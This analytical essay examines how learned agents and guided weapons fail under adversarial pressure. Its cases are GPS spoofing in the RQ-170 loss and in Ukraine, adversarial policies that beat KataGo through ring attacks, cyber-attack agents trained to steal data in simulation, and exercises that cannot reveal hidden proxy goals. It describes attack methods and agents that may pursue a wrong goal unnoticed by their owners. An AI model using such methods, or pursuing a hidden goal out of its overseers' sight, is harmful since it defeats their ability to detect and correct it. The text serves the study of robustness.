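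In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) define a drone as captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate its position and velocity estimates, and they establish the conditions necessary for capture. They distinguish overt attacks from covert ones, in which the spoofer tries to escape detection by the receiver and by navigation software with access to other sensors. According to their analysis, a captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. In their field test, they achieved capture and rudimentary control of a helicopter drone, but it built up navigation errors it could not recover from and crashed.

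Controlling a drone through spoofing without crashing it remained a research problem. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* lists the obstacles to a complete takeover by GPS alone and describes attacks on commercial DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber, using a signal generator operated with a keyboard or joystick. None of these experiments involved encrypted military signals. They make spoofing a plausible explanation for the loss of a drone, but the claim that spoofing landed one precisely on a chosen spot needs much stronger evidence.

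### The drone that landed in Iran

Operators lost contact with the RQ-170 on 29 November 2011, US time, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). The Air Force unit that flew it alerted the national command centre, but nobody on the American side knew at first whether Iran had noticed the loss. Iran Times' *US Air Force says it knows what brought drone down* reports that Iran announced on 4 December that it had brought down the aircraft. The international force in Afghanistan then acknowledged that operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). On 8 December Iranian television showed the RQ-170 nearly intact, with a dented left wing and banners hiding its underside.

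A week later, an Iranian engineer on one of the teams examining the drone gave the fullest account of the capture, speaking anonymously in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communication links, forcing it onto autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS coordinates. The drone landed near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran, while its computed position matched its home base in Afghanistan. He said Iran had learned the method from American drones it had captured or shot down earlier. He blamed the hidden damage on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the landing site and the home base.

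Some of this could have been made up afterwards, since anyone who had seen the banners could invent a reason for damage to the underside. A statement from September 2011, two months before the loss, carries more weight. An Iranian general responsible for electronic warfare told the Fars news agency that Iran could feed false information to a guided missile and change its path. That doesn't prove the capability existed, because armed forces boast, but he can't have shaped the claim to fit this incident.

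The Pentagon also issued its denial early, while the investigation was still under way. Its spokesman, Captain John Kirby, ruled out "hostile activity of any kind," Good Morning America reported. Unnamed officials told Government Executive that they had no evidence of hacking, but the article noted that it wasn't clear how they would know.

The Monitor, Fox News and The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) give conflicting accounts of what the drone does when it loses its link, a point central to the dispute.

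| Account | What the RQ-170 does after losing its link |
|---|---|
| Iranian engineer, in The Christian Science Monitor | Switches to autopilot and flies home by GPS |
| Intelligence sources, in Fox News | Circles for a set time, then returns to base or destroys itself |
| The Aviationist | Circles until the link returns or the fuel runs out |
| Senior US military source, in Fox News | Flies level and finds a place to land |

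If the military source was right, the drone could have landed intact in Iran after an ordinary loss of contact, and Iran only had to find it. Fox News reported in December that investigators considered an automatic landing of this kind a leading scenario, although they didn't know what had triggered it. If the drone should have circled instead, the engineer's account is incomplete, because jamming the link wouldn't by itself have made the drone go home and land. The malfunction account has the same gap. Fox News' intelligence sources said investigators were worried most by the drone's failure to carry out any of its programmed steps.

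The Aviationist further objected to the engineer's account because an aircraft needs the right heading and a path clear of obstacles to land, as well as the right altitude. It is hard to see how a drone following a landing routine for one airfield could come down at another with only minor damage, unless Iran had found a remarkably similar site.

### What the investigators said

A ten-week CIA review examined the loss. According to a former intelligence official who spoke to Fox News, investigators thought that one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending bad information to its operator, and were asking whether this had led the operator to land the aircraft by mistake. They had been unable to reproduce the malfunction, and not having the drone made the work harder.

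A congressional official familiar with the review called the loss a US technical problem, said that the data "was not lining up", and ruled out Iranian interference or jamming. The mismatch alone doesn't support that conclusion, because spoofing a drone's GPS receiver without also deceiving its inertial system would also make their data disagree. The review may have had better evidence, such as a record showing that the error began in a component no radio signal could reach, but nobody has published it.

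General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force chief of staff, told Reuters that the service understood what had caused the crash but declined to say what it was. This is compatible with the failed attempts at reproduction, since an engineer can identify a faulty data stream from recorded data without being able to make the fault happen again. According to Iran Times, which relays the interview, officials had earlier been looking at a combination of pilot error and technical malfunction. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone* reported that Schwartz was certain Iran had nothing to do with the loss. The fuller account in Iran Times contains no such statement, so it's safer to rely on the weaker claim that the Air Force understood the cause.

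The technical case against spoofing is stronger than any of these statements. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) reports that Humphreys and others found the Iranian claim not credible because the drone probably had access to encrypted military signals. American aeronautical engineers also objected that the RQ-170 took its flight path from an inertial system and didn't use GPS as its primary navigation sensor.

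A rough calculation supports the inertial objection. To make the drone compute a position at a base in Afghanistan while it was near Kashmar, a spoofer had to shift its apparent position by at least 225 kilometres. Within Humphreys's limit of 0.1 metres per second squared, building up that shift and holding it steady would take about 50 minutes. Halfway through, the false signal would misstate the drone's speed by 540 kilometres per hour, which a comparison with its airspeed sensor should reveal. The spoofer would also have to follow an aircraft designed to be hard to track throughout that time. A sudden jump would be faster but would conflict sharply with the inertial system.

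The calculation assumes that the software compared its sensors and acted on a disagreement, but not all aircraft do this, as the Hornet Mini shows. Shepard and colleagues mention a conjecture that the RQ-170 fell back on civilian GPS after Iran jammed the military signals. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that even combat-grade GPS was "very susceptible" to manipulation. A malfunction seems more likely than the landing the engineer described. But Iran could have jammed the link without controlling where the drone came down, and the public evidence against that possibility is much weaker.

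Investigators' failure to reproduce the fault is poor evidence of enemy action, because drones can also fail without leaving a clear cause. On 20 August 2011, three months before the RQ-170 was lost, the controller of another American drone, an EQ-4B Global Hawk, lost every sensor and control link over Afghanistan. Radar showed the aircraft flying on until ordinary turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that Air Force investigators couldn't determine a clear cause for that crash either.

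Little information released since 2012 helps explain why the RQ-170 came down. Air Cache, a hobbyist aviation site, requested the drone's specifications and official photographs under the Freedom of Information Act in July 2012, and the government refused because the project was classified. In February 2013 Iran broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory. In 2014 it displayed a copy of the aircraft, which people familiar with the original design called a static mock-up. Even if the video is genuine, it does not show how Iran obtained the drone. Neither the CIA nor the Air Force appears to have published its findings.

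No public source says the RQ-170 had a learned goal, and the accounts of its behaviour after losing a link all describe rules that engineers wrote. The case therefore shows how the cause of a failure can stay in dispute when an enemy with a plausible technique was nearby, wanted the credit and kept the aircraft, but it can't show that an enemy hid a wrong goal. For an owner who suspected the drone's own design, each of those facts would offer another explanation and weaken the evidence from a single loss. The dispute is clearer among the public than for the owner, because the Air Force may have reached a well-founded conclusion and kept it secret.

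### GPS interference with weapons in Ukraine

An investigator with a single lost aircraft can't look for a pattern. In the war in Ukraine, thousands of guided weapons have missed, and both sides have tried to work out why.

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers to preset coordinates by inertial navigation with GPS updates. Its hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, according to classified assessments of nearly 3,000 shells. Kyiv Post's *Off Target* cites these assessments from reports in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The cost per successful strike reportedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

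Jamming is the obvious cause, but the figures don't isolate its effect. According to the report, the data for the later months were incomplete. If the price of a shell stayed the same, a ninefold fall in the hit rate should have raised the cost of a hit ninefold, but it rose only about sixfold, so the two sets of figures don't quite agree. According to Kyiv Post, some crews may have skipped time-consuming programming steps. Some guided munitions from other countries also became less effective, for reasons nobody has explained. They included some that don't use GPS, and Russian GPS jamming can't directly explain their decline. The owner had 3,000 shells to study, and no enemy held the relevant records, but it still couldn't tell how much of the change came from interference.

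Russian glide bombs are a contrasting case. Ukrainian jamming had made many of them fall in open fields, but UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* (2026) reports a study of satellite images by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, which counted strikes on the tree lines where Ukrainian troops shelter. Near Selydove in 2025, bombs hit tree lines 1.3 times as often as random strikes would have. North of Mala Tokmachka in 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to about 3.5.

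The study attributes much of the improvement to controlled reception pattern antennas, whose multiple elements help the receiver separate satellite signals from jamming. Russia moved from four elements to sixteen in many of its bombs. But the researchers compared two different stretches of front and couldn't know where each bomb was aimed. Better reconnaissance, or a decision to bomb tree lines more often, would also have raised the ratio. Accuracy declined slightly between May and July 2026, which the researchers think may reflect Ukrainian adaptation.

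The commander of Night Watch, a Ukrainian electronic warfare unit, told the Kyiv Independent (*Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, 2026) that the unit's Lima stations had diverted 58 of 59 Kinzhals, which are Russian air-launched ballistic missiles. Nobody has confirmed the count independently. Lima's operators say that it combines jamming, spoofing and a signal that loads bad data into the missile's receiver, where the data stays after the missile has left the area.

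Hoffmann estimates that a short-range missile that loses satellite signals and relies on inertial navigation may still land within a few hundred metres of its target, so jamming alone probably wouldn't send one far into empty countryside. The missile would have to accept false data or break down. Ukraine doesn't disclose how often electronic warfare rather than in-flight failure brings down missiles and drones, and *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, says that the two can be hard to tell apart. The loss of the RQ-170 raises the same problem, but here the side claiming credit has an interest in selling a system as well as in the war.

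The defender can sometimes check what its interference did. Night Watch searches the wreckage of weapons for new ways to interfere with them. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says that its equipment detected more than 11,500 Russian drones over a year and neutralized about 7,500 of them, and that it confirmed the results by intercepting the drones' video. These are the company's own figures, and they cover interference with drones in general rather than GPS spoofing specifically. But intercepting the video lets the defender see what happened in the last seconds of a flight.

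Russia usually lacks the wreckage of its missiles, yet it seems to have diagnosed the problem. Mint reports that it raised the number of antenna elements from four to eight, then 16 and then 32, each time in response to an update of Lima. Night Watch and Lima's manufacturer needed three months to counter one of these increases. So an owner can sometimes diagnose a failure without the kind of wreckage that helped the Ukrainians identify the decoys. But this weakness was easy to suspect, since engineers on both sides knew that the weapons depended on satellites. The Russians could start with the right hypothesis and needed only to find out which kind of interference they faced. An owner whose weapon had an unsuspected proxy goal would not start with the right hypothesis, and in this war would probably try a better antenna first.

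Spoofing also sends drones to places that neither side chose. Russian transmitters in the Kaliningrad region can make Ukrainian attack drones miscalculate their position and stray toward the Baltic states and Finland, according to Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026). The Romanian report also describes a map showing interference along nearly all of NATO's eastern edge on 3 November 2026. A drone in the wrong country is much easier to notice than one over the wrong patch of woodland, and its owner can readily attribute the error to the region's frequent interference.

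Russia and Ukraine are now both trying to do without satellites and radio links. They already have drones that can lock on to a target by themselves, although a manufacturer quoted by Mint says that AI still can't navigate reliably over long distances. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on military radio technology, expects Russia to field large numbers of cheap cruise missiles by 2027 that navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. UA.News' *Russia is modernizing its missiles to counter Ukrainian electronic warfare* explains that conventional jamming can't stop these missiles and that Russian drones photograph Ukraine every day to supply the pictures. Such a missile would rely on the appearance of the ground, which the people living there can change, instead of a radio signal that an enemy can forge.

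## Attacks on learned shortcuts

Engineers who build a missile that steers by terrain pictures know which features it depends on, but nobody chooses the features that a trained network depends on. Training strengthens whatever features predict the right answer, and an opponent can look for cases where those predictions fail.

### How a network learns a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) established the term "shortcut learning" and argues that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem. It also points to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, which suggests that animals and people learn shortcuts too. For example, a student may pass an exam by memorizing old papers.

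According to research summarized in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features instead of the features that make an object what it is when the easy ones are enough to classify the training images correctly. Training changes a network in response to its errors, so once the network can classify nearly every training image by its background or texture, few errors remain to push it toward the harder features. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the shortcut works on them too and the average score is high. The paper also cites earlier work that blames unsuitable performance measures.

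In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) see both poor generalization and vulnerability to attack as signs of shortcut learning. They hope a single mathematical method could detect every kind of shortcut, but so far they offer only a roadmap.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The most thorough attack on such a weakness targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo learned by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores likely continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions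 the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the Go program KataGo by training an adversarial policy, a way of acting that makes one particular agent fail. They had a new network with random initial weights play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When planning ahead, the adversary queried KataGo's network to predict its replies, which required a working copy of KataGo but no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game and learn little, so the researchers started with older, weaker versions of KataGo, moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

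A game of Go ends when both players pass, and Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in force. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. But when they repeated the training against the protected program, they got a different and much stronger attack.

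This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Its training used about 14% of KataGo's computing budget. Yet the adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a novice on a public server.

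To win, the adversary builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. In a game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that any human of its usual strength would have found. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

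In the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation for why it misjudges ring-shaped groups. KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, layer by layer, so it could count a group's liberties by adding up partial counts passed along the connected stones. This gives the right total for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the partial counts can circulate and include the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is. Editing one of these positions to break the ring while keeping its other features removes the misjudgement.

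Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Losing all of those games would lower a program's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 1,000-game match between equal programs has a random error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it couldn't reveal the flaw. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

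Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and carried it out without a computer's help. American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023), which relays a Financial Times report, places him one level below the top amateur ranking. On a public server he won 14 of 15 games against a customized KataGo bot unconnected to the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo itself and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

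### Three defences and new attacks

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games started from ring positions. The adversary's wins dropped to 0 of 50 against a later version that searched only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games with KataGo searching 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence more fully, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

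| Defence | Wins by the original attack | Wins by a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | None | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The attack in the top row used 8% as much computing power as the defence. KataGo's developer later added positions from the researchers' newer attacks to the training, but another version of the ring attack still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

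In the nine rounds, each new KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and the next attacker usually found a variation that worked. Researchers trained the attack in the table against the final version alone, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version. Deeper search nearly stopped this attack. But the attacker from the ninth round, which took more computing power to train, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack, which matters if the attacker's resources are limited.

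The vision transformer tested Wu's explanation. If the fault lay in passing messages between neighbours, a different design should have avoided it, but it didn't. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against opponents like itself may never explore such positions. The transformer's failure is compatible with the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings were too rare in training to correct the mistake.

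Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find the differences between them subtle and defend against all of them equally easily. In one new kind of attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture, because a rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the move. Its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it weakened with deeper search.

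KataGo's defenders knew which weakness they were trying to remove and still couldn't remove it. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but an opponent that could retrain kept winning. No defence published since appears to have stopped such opponents.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) finds similar gaps in other agents trained by self-play, in games where players share a reward. An ordinary adversary is uninformative in these games because it can ruin the score by refusing to cooperate, so the method searches for partners that expose a weakness without sabotaging the game. One such partner cut an agent's reward from 240, its score with a copy of itself, to 4.6. The agent had learned to rely on players moving around each other clockwise, which works as long as its partners do the same.

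*When Actions Disappear* (2026) measures how much more an adversary harms self-play agents by choosing which of their moves to remove than by removing moves at random. In a family of small poker games, chosen removals did 2.2 times as much harm as random ones in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents didn't recover with further training. These games are far smaller than any military task, but the trend suggests that an enemy gains more from choosing the disturbance as the task gets more complex.

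### Renumbering a computer network

A learned agent can fail after a change that nobody optimized to break it. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to steal data from a simulated company network. Starting from a random office computer, the agent had 100 steps to reach the servers, find the data and send it to an outside machine. The researchers used five versions of the network for training and a sixth for testing. The versions differed only in their IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines, which real companies routinely change.

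Lukáš and colleagues compared three families of agents. The traditional learners (DQN and DDQN) estimated the value of each action by trial and error and then stopped learning. The second family used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b. In ReAct the model chose every action, while in LLM-BERT it analysed the situation and smaller models chose the action. The third family was designed to transfer to new networks. Its conceptual agent replaced addresses with descriptions such as "host with port 22 open", and MAML and Reptile could practise on the new network before the test.

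| Agent | Win rate on seen networks | Win rate on the unseen network |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | not reported | 6% |
| DQN (two variants) | 25% and 35% | 2% to 3% |
| DDQN | 100% or 0% (the paper gives both) | 0% |
| Conceptual | 95% in four of five training runs | 66% |
| MAML | 35% to 42% late in training | 40% |
| Reptile | unstable | 3% |
| LLM-BERT | 52% | 52% |
| ReAct | varied between networks | 95% |

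The traditional learners did worse on the unseen network than an agent acting at random. For DDQN, Lukáš and colleagues blame the text encoder, which represented the same situation very differently when only the addresses changed. But the paper contradicts itself about how well DDQN did on seen networks, so the size of its drop is unclear. DQN also failed, even though its input contained no addresses, so memorized addresses can't be the whole explanation. The language-model agents brought knowledge from earlier training on text, and the agents had unequal resources, so the table ranks complete designs without isolating the reason for any difference.

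Lukáš and colleagues also counted the types of action each agent chose at each step, among the runs still under way, and compared the pattern on a seen network with that on the unseen one. A successful attack moves from scanning to breaking in and then to taking data. On the unseen network, DQN, DDQN and Reptile mostly kept scanning until time ran out. The conceptual agent went through the phases in the right order, but slowly. ReAct also kept the order, and 12 of its 13 losses came from using up its allowance of invalid actions.

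Win rate alone would not have distinguished an agent that never got past scanning from one that had a sensible plan but got stuck in a loop. The study tested only one unseen renumbering, and no defender acted against the agents, so it shows that a small change can make a learned policy fail but not how well an adversary could exploit that failure.

### Did these agents have wrong goals?

The cyber agents' failures fit capability misgeneralization. An agent with a proxy goal would have broken in competently and then, for example, stolen the wrong file. The step-by-step diagnostic could miss that failure because it records each action's type but not its target. The owner would see a normal sequence of actions and a low win rate, and would have to check what the agent had taken. None of the traditional learners showed this pattern; they got stuck early.

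KataGo is a harder case because it plays fluently until the attack succeeds. It chooses moves using a learned estimate of its chance of winning, and that estimate is badly wrong about groups of stones that form rings. One could say that KataGo, like Ngo and colleagues' agent with a biased scoring component, competently steers toward positions in which its miscounted groups look safe. In more than 99.9% of ordinary games, this is nearly the same as trying to win, so alpha is under 0.001. But an opponent can make the two diverge at will, so beta is close to one.

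Shah and colleagues' test of capability, which is whether a little extra tuning is enough, gives this reading some support. Starting a fraction of a percent of training games from ring positions was enough to defeat the original attack. But new variations of the ring then beat the retrained program, while a human can quickly teach a novice to defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes without learning the general skill, which suggests a lack of competence after all.

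KataGo's behaviour during the games also fits a mistaken estimate better than a wrong goal. The adversary has to lure it into making a ring, whereas an agent that valued rings would build them unprompted. When KataGo detects that the ring is lost, its estimate of its chance of winning drops sharply, and in the games against Pelrine it resigned. The CoinRun agent showed no such reaction when it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

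More search also helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits and let it search longer. At 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. An agent with a wrong goal should not have returned to the intended one just by looking further ahead. (Search has limits, though. In five harder positions KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.)

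The passing trick comes closer to showing a wrong goal. In those games KataGo predicted that it would win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. Human players usually remove hopeless stones before they count the score, but the computer rules in these games don't. KataGo may have misjudged the official score, or it may have been estimating something like the human score fairly well. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the adversary's games looked nothing like KataGo's training games. Their experiments can't fully rule out either possibility, but on balance the Go results are evidence of false estimates and missing skill rather than a learned proxy goal.

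Attacks on Go programs are relevant to proxy goals because the method of attack doesn't depend on the cause of the failure. The adversary learned only from the results of its games and had no theory of liberties. The same search against an agent with a proxy goal could find situations in which that goal leads to defeat.

### How the flaw came to light

For about three years after KataGo appeared in 2019, enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it for analysis, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the flaw in that time. According to Wu, a notable ring turns up in top professional play only once every few years. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's summary, also contrasts positions that rarely occur in human games with a simple strategy that reliably produces them.

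Training the ring adversary would take about 2,200 days on one common research GPU, or about three weeks on a hundred of them. This strongly supports the view that an opponent exposes hidden weaknesses faster than ordinary use does.

But the attackers were researchers who wanted their attack to be known. They published the method and the games, gave records to Wu for training KataGo, and let the public play their adversary online for a month. An enemy could keep the same attack secret until using it, and the owner would still have to work out what caused the defeat.

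Diagnosing the failure was unusually easy in Go because the loser has a complete record of every move and can replay any position with one stone changed. Wang and colleagues did this and traced the difference between ring and non-ring positions to a few channels in one layer of the network. KataGo's own predictions were also much less accurate through most of the lost games than in self-play. An owner who stores an agent's predictions and later learns the true results could look for the same drop in accuracy, though the reconnaissance drone's owner may not learn those results.

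An enemy may also find the attack harder to develop than the researchers did, because the researchers could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Their adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. But Pelrine, who understood the principle behind the attack, beat Leela Zero by hand. An enemy without a copy of the target could therefore train against a similar system, work out why the attack succeeds and adapt it. Capturing one working drone could give the enemy a copy to train against instead.

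## Why exercises miss what combat shows

The researchers who trained an adversary against KataGo could play as many games as they liked and count every win as progress. The opposing force in a military exercise has only a few days, follows somebody else's plan and works under safety rules. Its job is usually to train soldiers or test a system, not to find ways to defeat one particular agent. Exercises may therefore never include a situation that would distinguish the agent's learned goal from the intended one, even if that situation is common in war.

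Four obstacles keep wartime conditions out of exercises. The opposing force copies tactics its own side already knows, and test ranges have few real enemy weapons or realistic targets. Safety rules restrict jamming near civilian users, and both sides hide their best measures until they need them. A condition appears in an exercise only if none of the four excludes it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each obstacle independently excluded half of the conditions an enemy could create in war, only one in sixteen would appear. Removing one obstacle would raise that to only one in eight.

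In practice the obstacles overlap, because when the enemy hides a measure well, the opposing force can't copy it and the range can't stock it. More than one condition in sixteen then gets past them, but some never do, however many exercises the owner runs. For those conditions $\alpha$ is zero, so the rule of thumb of $3/\alpha$ trials gives no finite number.

### Known tactics and stand-in threats

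An opposing force has good reason to copy the real enemy's tactics, since inventing its own might train soldiers against tactics they will never face. This gives the enemy some control over what the opposing force does in exercises. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government teams that test such systems during development, notes that adversaries actively conceal data on their plans and tactics and mislead American observers. In the reconnaissance drone example, the enemy could park its radars at the ends of tracks whenever a satellite passes overhead. The drone owner's opposing force would then do the same, and the drone would appear to work in every exercise.

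The guidebook also explains that testers can't try every condition, because weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly units and enemy actions could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. A team running one trial a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to get through a billion. Testers of ordinary machines avoid this by trying a well-chosen sample and assuming that similar conditions give similar results. That assumption is weaker for learned components, since there may be no physical model that predicts their output between tested points. Simulation is cheaper, but the guidebook acknowledges that it often fails to capture the complexity of real warfare.

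The usual example of testing that left out a threat is the AIM-9P, an American heat-seeking missile. Pilots drop burning flares to draw such missiles away. Engineers designed the AIM-9P to reject flares, and in tests it ignored American ones. When testers tried Soviet flares, which were dirtier and less uniform and burned differently, the missile followed them. The story is a recollection attributed to John Manclark, who in the 1980s commanded the secret US Air Force squadron that flew Soviet-made fighters. It circulates second-hand and without a count of shots, so it is better evidence that this kind of mistake happens than of how often the missile failed.

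The AIM-9P had no learned goal. Its engineers built the rejection rule around the flares they had, so in tests with American flares, "ignore whatever burns like an American flare" gave the same results as "ignore flares." A thousand more of those tests would have been just as reassuring. Testers exposed the flaw without a war because they needed only the enemy's hardware, which is much easier to get once the enemy is using it openly, as Russia did with its Gerbera decoys.

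### Jamming near civilian users

A jammer on a test range can also affect the airliners, ships, phones and telephone network clocks that use satellite navigation signals. An airliner 10 kilometres up has a line of sight to a transmitter on the ground from about 400 kilometres away. Whether the jammer disturbs its receiver depends on power and direction, but jamming strong enough to imitate front-line conditions is hard to confine to a range. In the United States the armed forces therefore coordinate such tests with the Federal Aviation Administration, which warns pilots in advance. Controllers can also ask for the jamming to stop if it endangers a flight.

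Because of these limits, exercises tend to have short, announced periods of jamming, while a unit near Pokrovsk may face it all day from several directions. An agent could learn a habit that works for ten minutes without satellite signals but fails after two hours. The people running the exercise also know when the jammer is on. If a drone goes astray then, they blame the jamming, and if it goes astray at another time, they look for a fault in the drone. They never have to practise telling the two causes apart, which is the hard part in war.

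Testers can avoid the restrictions by working in a shielded chamber or by feeding false signals into the receiver through a cable. Both methods work well for testing how a receiver responds. But a drone in a chamber can't fly a 100-kilometre mission, and a wrong goal may affect the drone's behaviour only later in the mission, after the interference has changed its route.

### Measures held back for war

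Wartime reserve modes are settings or procedures that an armed force doesn't use in peacetime so that enemies can't learn to counter them. A radar, for example, may have frequencies and pulse patterns that its crews never transmit in peacetime, because foreign ships and satellites record its signals. An agent trained on those recordings would first encounter the hidden patterns in combat. The agent's own side may also have reserve modes, and if exercises can't use them without revealing them, the agent may have to work beside unfamiliar friendly signals on the first day of a war.

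Britain's use of "Window" in the Second World War is a classic example of a countermeasure kept secret until combat. Strips of foil cut to about half the wavelength of a German radar reflect its signal strongly, and a cloud of them fills the screen with false echoes. Britain had tested Window by 1942 but held it back for more than a year, partly because Germany could copy it and use it against British radar. German scientists had discovered the same effect, which they called *Düppel*, and kept it secret for the same reason. British bombers first dropped the strips over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. Britain lost 12 of the 791 aircraft it sent, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city.

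Germany's secrecy about *Düppel* had also slowed its own work on a defence. Exercises could not have prepared radar crews for a measure that their commanders wouldn't discuss. Once Britain used Window openly, the failure was obvious. Germany changed its night-fighter tactics and introduced a radar with a longer wavelength, and British losses climbed again. On the Nuremberg raid of 30 March 1944, Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft.

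The German recovery supports the view that combat exposes a weakness quickly, but the Germans already knew what foil does to radar. Like the Russians facing Lima, they started with the right explanation, which the owner of an agent with an unsuspected proxy goal would not have. The first use of a secret countermeasure also changes an agent's surroundings everywhere at once, so it may accidentally create situations in which the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

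### Marines against a detector

An exercise can overcome some of these obstacles if it lets the opponent act freely. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes one such test in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story with an interview. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, the organizers turned the test into a game that any Marine could win by touching the sensor robot without being detected.

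All eight Marines got through undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked. This is a first-hand account from Phil Root of DARPA, who describes setting up the contest, but it reaches readers through Scharre's book, and neither the book nor the article supplies test data. Eight misses in eight attempts would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 31% even if the attempts had been independent, which they weren't, since some of the Marines moved in pairs. Scharre says the result doesn't indicate what such systems could do by 2023.

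The Marines in the game were apparently the same people who had supplied the system's six days of training data. The main change on the seventh day was that they now wanted to avoid detection. They did not need to optimize a pattern, copy the software or know anything about neural networks. This is good evidence that a motivated opponent can expose in a day failures that a week with cooperative people would miss.

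As with the patterned cars, the failure was in recognition, not goals. The organizers could also see it at once, because they had stated what counted as winning and a Marine was standing next to the robot. A similar game for the reconnaissance drone would let the opposing force use any method and reward it for every radar the drone failed to photograph. Somebody would probably try using the woods. But the game works only if its organizers reveal where the radars were, and it can't include measures the players don't have.

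### What the American rules require

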